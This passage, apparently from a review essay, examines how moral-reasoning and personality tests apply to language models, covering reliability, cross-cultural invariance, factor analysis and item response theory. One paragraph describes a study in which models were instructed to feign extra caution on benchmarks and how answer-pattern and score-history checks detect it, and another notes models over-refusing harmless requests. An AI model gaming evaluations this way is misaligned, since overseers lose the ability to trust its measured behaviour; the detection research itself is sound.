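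In the clear scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the decent action by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did. Most of Llama's 30-point drop therefore came from having any extra text at all, rather than from its unpleasant content. On Norm Bank, however, Gemma's gap between unpleasant and neutral texts was 53 points. The biggest effects came from small models, and in MoralChoice Shaw and colleagues allowed only three tokens (words or pieces of words) for an answer, which left no room for reasoning. A larger model that reasons before it answers might ignore the extra text.

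### When two judges agree

Rewording changes the answers, and the score can also depend on who marks them. Crain advises anyone using Kohlberg's interview to have several people score a sample independently, and to check that they agree before scoring the rest. Researchers who use language models as judges could do the same with little effort.

Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading when most answers fall into a few categories. Two judges who assigned stages at random, in the proportions that Kasat and colleagues report for their 13 models, would agree on about 41% of the answers. If two real judges agreed on 70%, kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, would be

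(.70 − .41) / (1 − .41) ≈ .49

This is only moderate agreement, and agreement depends heavily on the task. The two models that recorded choices for Huang almost always agreed, but they only had to identify which option a text favoured, which is easier than deciding whether an argument is principled.

Even high agreement between the judges wouldn't prove their scores correct, because two models that both score lofty language too highly would assign the same wrong stage.

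### Splitting up the error

Lee Cronbach, after whom alpha is named, and his colleagues developed generalizability theory to handle several sources of error at once. Researchers estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, instead of calculating one reliability figure. They can then work out which part of the test to enlarge.

Libert and colleagues do this for two sources. Suppose a model acts in 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of trials with five wordings of one story, with 100 trials per wording. The variance of these rates is .056. Sampling error would account for .5 × .5 / 100 = .0025 of that, so about .054 comes from the wording. More trials would shrink the sampling error but not the variance due to wording.

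A full analysis of a benchmark would also include dilemmas and judges. In an invented example, real differences between models have a variance of 40 on a 100-point scale. Models have different strengths from dilemma to dilemma (variance 200), react differently to wordings (120) and vary from run to run (60). Judges also favour some models over others (10). A judge who is equally strict with every model doesn't affect the comparison. For *d* dilemmas, *w* wordings of each, *r* runs of each wording and *j* judges, the error variance is

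200 / *d* + 120 / (*d* × *w*) + 60 / (*d* × *w* × *r*) + 10 / *j*

Reliability is 40 divided by the sum of 40 and this error.

| Design | Answers per model | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dilemmas, one wording, one run, one judge | 20 | 29.0 | .58 |
| The same with ten runs | 200 | 26.3 | .60 |
| The same with five wordings | 100 | 21.8 | .65 |
| The same with three judges | 20 | 22.3 | .64 |
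| 100 dilemmas, one judge | 100 | 13.8 | .74 |
| 100 dilemmas, three judges | 100 | 7.1 | .85 |

Repeating each question ten times is easy but improves reliability almost not at all in this example. Adding new dilemmas helps much more, though with a single judge, reliability could never exceed 40 / 50 = .80, however many dilemmas were added. Real variances will differ, so researchers should estimate them in a small trial before deciding how to spend their budget. Elm and Weber describe a human version of the largest component as "story pull", meaning that people may reason at different levels depending on how familiar a story is to them.

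### Measuring coherence instead

Reliability limits validity but doesn't guarantee it. A score with a reliability of .76 can't be expected to correlate above about .87 (√.76) with anything else, but even a perfectly reliable score may correlate with nothing of interest. A model that answers "no" to every question will get the same score every time, but the score will measure its tendency to answer "no" rather than its moral reasoning.

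Libert and colleagues try to turn consistency into a measure of competence that needs no answer key. In one of their scenarios, an AI system detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend a dearer plan to a confused elderly customer. The third is about disclosing a financial firm's data policy. The researchers combined the five wordings with five levels of stakes, such as the size of the leak, and ran each combination 100 times. They scored four properties:

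| Property | What a model must do for a high score |
|---|---|
| Stability | Act equally often whatever the wording |
| Monotonicity | Change in only one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rise |
| Decisiveness | Act nearly always or nearly never at each level of stakes |
| Pareto viability | Take the option that everyone affected prefers and everyone in authority permits |

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four property scores, so a zero on any property makes the overall score zero. Average scores ranged from .53 for GPT-5.4 to .75 for Kimi K2.6. Success in one scenario didn't carry over to the others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .99 on the leak scenario and .21 on the data policy scenario.

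The fourth property makes this more than a retest. A model that always acts would get full marks on the first three but zero on the fourth, because it would be right in only half of the cases where everyone agrees. However, the first and third properties overlap. If a model always acts with three wordings and never with the other two, its choice is completely predictable for any given wording, but its average rate is 60%, so its decisiveness is 1 − 4 × .6 × .4 = .04. Its stability is also close to zero, so the formula penalises its sensitivity to wording twice.

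Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models aren't yet "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". That is a lot to infer from three scenarios, which they didn't test on people. They avoid a human baseline because people disagree about values, but a baseline could still measure how much rewording changes each person's choices.

A model can also score high while following a bad policy. Several of the smaller models did well on the leak scenario by doing what the site's engineer asked, whether the leak was contained or threatened a school, while still responding correctly when everyone agreed. A support agent would score a perfect 1 if it pushed the more expensive plan on every confused pensioner except when everyone involved opposed it. Libert and colleagues accept this and describe coherence as a minimum standard for any acceptable system, whatever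 values it is supposed to follow.

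## Whether a test means the same across cultures and languages

A test-taker can be consistent and still score low on a moral reasoning test because its designers had other people in mind. Kohlberg's critics have long argued that his top stages, 5 and 6, describe how educated Western liberals defend their opinions, by appealing to individual rights, agreements between free citizens and laws that anyone may criticise. Someone brought up to put family duty or religious law first might reason just as carefully and end up at Stage 3 or 4.

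### Kohlberg's stages outside the West

In 1985 the psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies that had used Kohlberg's interview in 27 cultures. The lower stages appeared almost everywhere. But he found no postconventional reasoning in any of the eight tribal or village societies, as Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) report in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*. Snarey concluded that the theory was culturally biased because Kohlberg had developed it largely with people who lived in cities.

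The sharpest divide in his review was between cities and villages. Stage 5 reasoning is about how strangers can make fair laws for one another, and people who settle disputes face to face with neighbours they have always known may have little use for it. If so, the villagers' scores correctly record which arguments they use but don't show that they reason less well.

Snarey also found moral ideas that the scoring system didn't recognise. Indian participants appealed to the unity of all life, including plants and animals. Taiwanese participants could get different scores depending on whether they took the role of a son or a father. In Ladakh, in northern India, Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople, even though monks are the obvious moral experts there and had spent years studying the subject. The researchers who tested them thought the interview had missed what the monks had learned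 about cooperation and nonviolence, not that the monks reasoned worse.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder objected more broadly that Kohlberg had mistaken one kind of morality for the whole of it. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues asked people in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar and in Chicago to judge 39 acts. Hindus in Bhubaneswar considered it among the worst of these for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Shweder later distinguished an ethic of autonomy (harm, rights and justice) from an ethic of community (the duties of one's role) and an ethic of divinity (purity and the sacred). A textbook chapter, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development*, places Kohlberg's theory closest to the ethic of autonomy. An argument about a son's duty to his dead father's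 soul would therefore score low on Kohlberg's scale, however well someone made it.

John Gibbs, a former colleague of Kohlberg's, defended part of the universality claim in a 2007 review co-written with Snarey. It covered 75 studies in 23 countries and found much the same basic values and the same early stages across cultures. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg’s Theory* sums up the two reviews by saying that people seem to go through the stages in the same order but at different rates. However, the studies in the 2007 review used a questionnaire designed by Gibbs that only measures up to Stage 4, so they can't be used to test the charge about the higher stages.

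### Structure, loadings and intercepts

Statistics can detect some kinds of cultural bias. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in every group. To test for it, psychologists usually assume that a person's answer to an item depends on the construct as follows, apart from random error:

rating = intercept + loading × construct

The loading is how much the rating rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept is the rating someone with an average level of the construct would give. Researchers then check three things in order.

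| Step | What must be the same in every group | What it allows researchers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which items belong together | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric invariance | The loadings | How strongly the construct goes with other things |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts | Average scores |

Here is an invented example of what goes wrong at the last step. Three items measure loyalty on a scale from 1 to 5, and one of them is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." People in two countries are equally loyal on average. Measured in standard deviations from that average, both countries are at 0. Every item has a loading of 0.5 and an intercept of 3, except that the second country's translation uses a milder word for "loyal", which is easier to agree with and raises that item's intercept to 3.6. The average ratings are

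First country: (3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 3.0

Second country: (3 + 3 + 3.6) / 3 = 3.2

A researcher who assumes equal intercepts will conclude that the second country is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations more loyal. A single word produces this difference, which is about as large as the gain students made on the DIT from discussing dilemmas.

An invariance test would probably catch this item, given enough people, because it differs from the other two. But if all three items used the milder word, every intercept would be 3.6, no item would stand out, and the items would pass the invariance test. The researcher would then report a difference of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 standard deviations and have statistical support for believing it. Invariance tests work by finding items that differ from the others, so they can't detect a bias that all the items share.

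*Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test* (Han, 2023) examined a short version of the DIT with three stories and 24 questions. In each question, the test-taker chooses the most important of three reasons, only one of which is postconventional. More than 1,300 students at a university in the southern United States took it. Han checked whether it measured the same thing among 644 Republicans, 293 Democrats, 201 independents and 151 others. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, the model scored .943 with only the structure held equal across groups, .944 with equal loadings and .945 with equal intercepts. Researchers usually start to worry when the index drops by more than .01, so the short DIT passed. It also passed for gender and religion. All these comparisons were among students at one American university, which limits what the pass means for other cultures and languages.

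Han's result is good evidence that no individual question works differently for Republicans. It doesn't rule out Emler's suspicion, because the test would also pass if all 24 postconventional options sounded equally liberal. Han also notes that all the data came from the United States, so the result isn't evidence about Ladakh.

### Checking one question at a time

Differential item functioning is the same problem at the level of a single item. It occurs when people who are equal on the construct answer an item differently because of their group. To find such items, researchers match people by their score on the test. Suppose that among students who choose 12 of the 24 postconventional options, 60% of the women but only 40% of the men choose the postconventional option in a question about Heinz. These men and women have the same total score, so something about that question probably favours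 women.

The gap between two groups on an item may be about the same at every level of ability, which is a difference in intercepts, or it may grow or shrink with ability, which is a difference in loadings. One way to look for both, described in Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning*, is to compare a model that assumes the item works identically in the two groups with a model that lets it differ.

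*Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2019) applied such checks to the short DIT, partly in response to Gilligan's objection. It found no question that favoured men or women among 353 American students. But only 81 of the students were men, and because the researchers were checking 24 questions, they set a strict significance threshold of .002 to avoid false alarms. As a result, a question would be flagged only if men and women differed on it by roughly 20 percentage points or more. Han's later study, with 197 men, found only negligible differences. Choi and colleagues left comparisons between cultures to future research.

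### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire abroad

Haidt and Graham meant the MFQ to cover moral concerns that Kohlberg had neglected, but it may not work the same way everywhere. In 2020 Iurino and Saucier tested a short version in 27 countries and found that the five foundations often failed to appear as five separate factors. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports the opposite for 30 societies, both Western and non-Western. Even if that is right, a stable structure is only the first of the three steps, and it doesn't justify comparing countries' average scores.

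Data from Norway show how easily the foundations can run together. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, give summary statistics for 1,282 Norwegians who took the full questionnaire. Care and fairness correlated .61, and their alphas were .62 and .64. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is

.61 / √(.62 × .64) ≈ .97

The same calculation gives .96 for loyalty and authority. Alpha may underestimate the reliability of such varied items, so the true correlations could be somewhat lower. Even so, the Norwegians' answers look more like two clusters (care and fairness in one, the remaining three foundations in the other) than five separate foundations.

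Mohammad Atari, working with Haidt, Graham and others, published a replacement, the MFQ-2, in 2023. It has 36 new items and six scales, because the team split fairness into equality and proportionality. Under the old questionnaire, a person who wanted everyone to earn the same and a person who wanted pay to match output could both give fairness the highest rating. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) reports that the team developed the MFQ-2 with studies in 25 populations and showed that it was invariant across them. This improves comparisons between people but has no direct bearing on models, whose answers may relate to the six scales differently or not at all.

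### Three things a change of language can reveal

Researchers who give models translated tests have often used the same experiment to draw conclusions about the models' values, their knowledge of other cultures and the tests themselves, but each kind of conclusion needs a different comparison.

| Question | What researchers should compare |
|---|---|
| Do the model's own values differ by language? | Its answers in each language, with no persona |
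| Can it portray a culture? | Its answers in character and the answers of people from that culture, including how much they disagree |
| Does the translated test still measure the same thing? | How each item works in each language, and whether the model understands it |

Researchers first have to check whether a model understands the test in each language. If it misreads the Hindi version, a low score in Hindi is no evidence about its values.

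The earliest multilingual study of models with the DIT shows the difficulty. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) used the nine dilemmas and three of the models from Tanmay and colleagues' earlier study, and some researchers worked on both. The models' average P scores follow; random ranking would score about 31.

| Language | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat 70B | GPT-4 |
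|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 51.2 | 40.7 | 54.1 |
| Russian | 42.3 | 40.6 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| Swahili | 39.1 | 30.3 | 47.4 |
| Hindi | 25.6 | not tested | 42.4 |

The researchers translated the dilemmas with Google's software, asked native speakers to check the results, and translated the dilemmas back into English to see whether the meaning had changed. The native speakers changed only a word or two per dilemma. But Llama2-Chat sometimes answered Swahili and Chinese prompts in English, and its input limit was too short for the Hindi version. The researchers dropped Arabic because two of the models reached their length limits before they finished answering. They also used the software to translate the models' answers into English before scoring them, which could have introduced more errors.

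The lowest scores are in the languages with the least training text, so poor comprehension most likely explains the results in Hindi and Swahili, as Khandelwal and colleagues also think. For Russian, they speculate that the models had picked up the values of Russian speakers, because GPT-4 and Llama2-Chat gave different verdicts in Russian than in English, and Russia is far from the English-speaking countries on a well-known map of cultural values. But ChatGPT's verdicts were quite similar in the two languages, and all three models gave clearly different verdicts in Russian and Chinese, even though Russia and China are close on that map.

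The scores on individual dilemmas don't fit a cultural explanation well either. GPT-4's score on the Heinz story fell from 64 in English to 27 in Hindi. On the story about Rajesh and his vegetarian neighbours, where Indian values should matter most, it scored 41 in English and 43 in Hindi.

People, too, can answer differently in another language without any change in their culture. They are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, perhaps because it has less emotional force. Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. It notes that this conflicts with evidence that models' Western slant includes low ratings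 for purity. Changing the language changed the models' answers, but apparently did not bring them closer to those of the people who speak it.

### Models playing members of other cultures

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had six open models answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 cultures, 50 times for each culture. The models were small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Münker concludes that models understate moral differences between cultures. Human averages varied considerably between countries, especially on authority, loyalty and purity, while Llama 3.1 8B's averages varied little.

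The results vary more between models than that conclusion suggests. Changing the persona's culture made a statistically significant difference to only two of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, but to 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These differences could also be in the wrong direction. Münker's comparison with real people should settle that, but its units are unclear, because it reports average gaps of up to 4.3 between human and model answers when the largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4. Münker also wrongly lists liberty instead of proportionality as one of the six MFQ-2 scales. I trust the finding that the models differ in how much they respond to a cultural persona, but little else in the paper.

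Haslett and colleagues published a larger comparison in December 2025. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models the MFQ-2 and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and tax cheating are ever justifiable. The models included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, all since superseded. Each model answered in both English and Chinese, and did so as an American, as a Chinese person and with no assigned nationality. The researchers repeated each condition 20 times and compared the models' answers with those of about 500 people from each country on the MFQ-2 and more than 2,300 from each on the survey.

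All 20 models answered more like Americans, even though the Chinese government requires models made in China to reflect socialist values. Similarity was the cosine between two sets of answers, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for unrelated ones.

| | MFQ-2 | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| How much closer the models were to Americans than to Chinese people | .175 | .30 |
| Gain in similarity from using the respondents' language | .017 | .042 |
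| Gain from giving the model their nationality | .014 | .038 |
| Gain from using a model made in their country | .004 | .008 |

Both the models' own answers and their portrayals had an American slant, and changing the language or persona did little to remove it. On the World Values Survey, this was partly because the models, like Americans, rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

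The MFQ-2 result is harder to interpret because the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. That can happen only if the Chinese respondents differed more from one another than the Americans did, which lowers any profile's similarity to them, including a model's. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model leaned towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did, so the slant is real, but the .175 figure overstates it. The spread among Chinese respondents also supports the criticism in *Moral Development in Culture* of researchers who describe whole countries as individualist or collectivist when both outlooks coexist within them.

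Care was the only foundation that helped explain the gap, and leaving it out reduced the gap by about a third. Americans and models gave the care items their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents gave them middling ones. Chinese people may value care less relative to other things, or the Chinese care items may be harder to agree with, as in the example of the milder word for "loyal". Haslett and colleagues adjusted every respondent's ratings to the same average and spread, which removes a general habit of giving high or low ratings but not an unequal intercept on particular items. They also suggest that developers train models to avoid harm. That training would raise care ratings whatever country a model came from, so a model could resemble Americans on care without having learned anything specifically American.

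### Close to the average without reading the questions

A model's answers can also resemble a population's average by accident. Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian MFQ to six open models in 2026, two specialised in Norwegian. To pass the MFQ's two control questions, they required an answer in the lower half of the scale on whether being good at mathematics matters for right and wrong, and in the upper half on whether doing good is better than doing bad. Of the human respondents, 92.2% passed, and someone answering at random would pass a quarter of the time.

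Three models passed more often than humans did, and the other three, including both models specialized for Norwegian, passed far less often. Those three still had average scores close to those of Norwegians on every foundation. But a model can get close by answering 4 to every question, since that gives 24 out of 36 on each foundation and the Norwegian averages run from 20 to 27. When the researchers reversed the numbering of the answers, Qwen3-8B's chance of passing fell from 99% to about 30%, so it had probably been responding to the position of the numbers.

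For the models that passed, Andersen and Dichas calculated a squared distance from the Norwegian average, adjusted for how much Norwegians vary. With five foundations, Norwegians' own squared distances average 5. Gemma 4 E4B scored 3.65 without any persona, so it was closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian. Asking it to answer as a Norwegian adult lowered the figure to 2.05, a 44% reduction in squared distance but only a 25% reduction in distance. The persona also described the respondent's moral outlook as moderate, which might bring a model closer to the average of almost any country. Changing only "Norwegian" to "Brazilian" in the persona would show how much of the reduction was specific to Norway.

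The same persona raised Qwen3-8B's chance of passing with reversed numbering from about 30% to 98%. When researchers compare a model's answers with and without a persona, one set of answers may therefore depend on the content of the questions and the other on their layout.

### Which checks work on models

Back-translation works as well for models as for people, but it can miss the same errors. One translator may turn "fair" into a word that means "equal", and another may turn it back into "fair", so the English looks perfect even though the translated item measures something else. Native speakers should therefore read the translation without seeing the original and explain what each item means. Researchers can have the model do this too. They should also give it control questions and an ordinary exam in each language to find out whether a low moral score is part of a general weakness in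 that language.

Checks on single items also work for language models, in a simpler form. A researcher can ask one model the same questions in two languages and look for an item whose rating changes much more than the others. If five of the six loyalty items get almost the same rating in English and Norwegian, but the sixth goes from 2 to 4, bilingual readers should examine the sixth before anyone draws conclusions about Norwegian values. Giving both versions to bilingual people would show whether their ratings of the item change too. The check can't prove that the translation is at fault, because the model may really respond to that subject differently in Norwegian.

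Tests of measurement invariance are much harder to apply to language models. To estimate a loading, researchers need many test-takers who differ on the construct, and Han left out every group with fewer than 100 people. Haslett and colleagues had ten models from each country, several of them versions of the same product. Running one model 20 times doesn't help, because the runs differ by chance and not on the construct. Andersen and Dichas couldn't calculate how answers to different items correlate, because they asked each question in a separate conversation. They could calculate how far a model's averages were from those of Norwegians, but they couldn't tell whether the loyalty items measured loyalty in the model.

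## Whether models form a population that can be measured

Invariance tests are an application of factor analysis, a method for working out which attributes underlie a set of answers. Factor analysis needs many test-takers because it relies entirely on the differences between them. If people who say they start conversations at parties also tend to say they make friends quickly, a psychologist can infer a common cause and call it extraversion. If everyone gave the same answers, the psychologist couldn't tell which items belong together.

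The formula for a rating (intercept + loading × construct, plus random error) shows why. When the errors on two items are unrelated, the items vary together only because of the construct:

covariance = first loading × second loading × variance of the construct

If two items have loadings of 0.5 and 0.8 on a construct whose variance across many people is 1, their covariance is 0.40. If one person takes the test 400 times, the level of the construct is the same each time, so its variance is zero and so is the items' covariance. The 400 answer sheets show how much that person's answers vary, but not which items measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha depends on the same covariances, so it has the same problem.

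### Three ways to count individuals

Researchers who want to use these methods on language models first have to decide what counts as an individual.

| Individual | What makes the answers differ | What researchers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | Differences between models | There are enough separate models to form a sample |
| Each persona played by one model | The descriptions in the prompts | The personas' traits go together as real people's do |
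| Each run of one model | Chance in the choice of words | A run is like a draw from the many people whose writing trained the model |

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and tests of sexism and racism. They did not calculate Cronbach's alpha or run a factor analysis because it was unclear how to build a suitable sample of models.

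There is some evidence that models are distinct individuals. *Machine individuality* (2026) collected about 75 million ratings from ten open models, which rated words on 14 scales. The analysis set aside what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and chance. The remaining differences formed a distinctive pattern for each model that was consistent across the scales. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models also rely on different moral foundations from one another and from a representative human sample, and that more capable models differ more. But factor analysis usually needs hundreds of individuals, and *Machine individuality* had only ten.

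A researcher can solve the shortage of test-takers by writing as many personas as necessary, but personas may not behave statistically like people. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), gpt-oss-120b answered questionnaires in Korean while playing well over 100 personas, several times each. A persona's score varied between repetitions only 34% to 38% as much as a standard measurement model implied, so the usual formulas for the precision of a score would give the wrong figure.

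### Human personality structures in model answers

The most direct evidence on the second and third choices comes from personality tests, which have a well-established factor structure in people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item test of the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. Each model answered as 100 personas, each described in short statements such as "I love to hike." Without personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

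People's answers to the items form five groups, one for each trait, but none of the language models' answers did. Researchers usually want a fit index of at least .95. When each language model could see its earlier answers, the five-factor model's fit was .58 for GPT-4, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2. That standard is hard to meet, since the fit for human answers to a similar questionnaire was only .71. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree raised the fit for human answers to the Big Five test to a roughly acceptable level, but the calculation failed to reach a solution for the language models' answers.

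A second experiment suggests that the models' tendency to agree was one reason. Sühr and colleagues compared the models, without personas, with more than a million people on a questionnaire that includes opposite statements, such as some describing an outgoing person and others describing a reserved one. They flipped the scores on the reversed statements, then subtracted the average of those from the average on the ordinary statements. A consistent person gets about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 got 0.6, and the other two models about 1.5.

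These problems did not show up in alpha, which averaged .94 for Llama 2 and .92 for GPT-4, compared with .87 for people. Yet Llama 2's answers fit poorly (.49) even when each trait had its own one-factor model.

The personas may explain part of the failure. A sentence about hiking doesn't specify how anxious or tidy someone is, so the model has little to base a coherent character on. Human actors given the same 100 descriptions might not reproduce the five factors either, and testing them would show how much of the failure comes from the descriptions.

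Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, treated each model as a population. They compared 365 British adults with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using a 60-item questionnaire on six personality dimensions and a 42-item test of dark traits such as sadism. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which ruled out factor analysis for that model. The other two models' answers to the dark-traits test had too little in common for the method to work. On the personality questionnaire, the human answers formed mostly sensible groups, while these two models' factors were largely arbitrary. For both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whatever their subject.

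Average scores alone would have been misleading. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but the scores probably didn't measure cruelty, because runs that scored higher on cruelty also scored higher on honesty and humility (a correlation of .40, compared with −.33 in people).

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the traits may not exist in language models. This goes beyond the evidence because, as they acknowledge, a test can't be validated on a single individual. If a model is one individual, 400 runs should produce no trait structure, whether or not it has traits. They answer that cruelty and honesty should at least be negatively correlated in an individual's scores. But correlations within one individual can differ from those between people. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slower ones, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.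 The study is good evidence against treating runs of these models as a sample of people, but weak evidence about whether the models have traits.

All of these models are long out of date, and the structure may depend on the model. In an exploratory check of 13 models whose answers varied together enough to analyse, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found stronger signs of the expected structure in larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

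### One large dimension across 50 models

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) returned to treating each model as an individual, but with many more models. They gave 45 questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety to religion, to 50 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for the combinations of scores on which the models differed most.

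The first dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. The first correlated, positively or negatively, at more than .50 with 32 of the 45 questionnaires, including tests of empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. No human trait obviously connects all of these.

Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model describes itself as having experiences. Models that scored high on it agreed more with statements about inner life, such as bodily symptoms and emotional distress. When the researchers asked every model to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on some items, including ones about mental imagery and inner speech. A score based on the items where disagreement fell correlated .86 with the dimension.

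Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis then rated what 300 of the items were about. Items about inner life tended to go with the high end of the dimension. Socially desirable items tended to go with the low end, and this link was stronger. Together, six rated properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely items were tied to the dimension. Training is a plausible source of the dimension, since developers may teach models to be agreeable and not to pose as human. However, models from the same company can score far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, on a scale where the highest score was 8.05.

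The 47.1% overstates how much of the models' answers one dimension explains. The researchers built each questionnaire's score from its leading dimension and dropped the others, so the figure describes those scores, not the 1,354 items they summarize. Even so, two models can differ on a dozen questionnaires because of one habit of answering. Researchers could control for that habit, as psychologists control for verbal ability.

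The MFQ was one of the 45 questionnaires. For the 34 models that answered every item, the analysis kept two dimensions rather than five. The Norwegians' answers also looked more like two clusters than five, but those clusters may not match the models' two dimensions. With 34 models and 32 items, neither the number of dimensions nor their content is well established.

### Item response theory

Factor analysis looks for the attributes behind a test. Item response theory assumes an attribute and estimates where each test-taker and each item lie on it. It deals with a weakness of percentage scores, which is that 80% on an easy test and 80% on a hard one look the same. The chance that a test-taker gets an item right is

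P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − *b*)))

The difficulty, *b*, is the level of ability at which the chance is one half. The discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the chance rises around that level. Here are the chances for two items with *a* = 1.5:

| | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Item with *b* = 0 | .50 | .82 |
| Item with *b* = −3 | .989 | .998 |

The first item separates the two test-takers well, while both almost always pass the second. Many moral benchmarks contain items like the second, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. The information an item gives is *a*² × P × (1 − P). At ability 1, this is about .34 for the first item and .0055 for the second, so a test would need about 60 of the easy items to match one of the harder ones.

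*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this result to choose items close to each model's estimated ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, in a project with the UK AI Security Institute. On three of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to rank models almost as the full versions did, with correlations of .92 to .94.

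They also used the method to detect dishonest test-taking. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. The researchers instructed models to behave with maximum caution, either on every item or only on certain ones. Checking for improbable patterns caught 90% to 97% of the selective cases but only 35% of the uniform ones, which looked like a more cautious model. Comparing scores with the same model's earlier results caught 84% of the uniform cases. Together the two checks caught at least 94%, though the pattern check alone also flags one honest model in ten. Moral benchmarks could use both checks, but a model trained to evade them would be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

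The shortage of test-takers is a problem here too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 most discriminating items. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding assumptions about which values are plausible raised this to 68% and 76%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also stresses that the models need to range widely in capability, because an item's difficulty depends on which models attempt it.

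*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses many more models, 4,395 from a public leaderboard, though many of the leaderboard's models are variants of a few originals.

Another remedy, explored in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), is to record the probability a model assigns to each answer instead of only whether the answer is right. In simulations for *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), probabilities allowed accurate estimates of item difficulty with two test-takers, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64. The simulations used the simplest version of item response theory, in which all items discriminate equally, and the simulated test-takers fit the theory by design. Results from two real models could not show whether the items measure one attribute.

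### Ability when the answers are contested

In a mathematics test, "ability" has a natural meaning because the key is correct. In item response theory itself, it means only whatever makes the keyed answers more likely. Reversing the key of every item turns P into 1 − P, and

1 − P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (−ability − (−*b*))))

This is the same formula with the signs of ability and difficulty changed. The reversed test fits the data equally well, and the best model becomes the worst. If a researcher scored sacrificial dilemmas this way, the statistics would place models on a line from refusing sacrifices to accepting them but couldn't show which end was better.

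The safety benchmarks already have this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score the safe response as correct, which means refusing on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and answering on OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. Models' abilities on the two had a strong negative correlation, meaning that models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Across the eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance in ability, and three explained 77%. An overall "safety ability" would therefore depend on how someone weighted the benchmarks.

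*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the curve to study propensities such as risk aversion, where both too little and too much cause failure. Each item has a lower and an upper limit, and the chance of success is highest midway between them. With limits of −2 and 2 and a basic slope of 1.5, the formula gives a chance of 1.00 at a propensity of 0, about 0.51 at 2 and 0.01 at 4.

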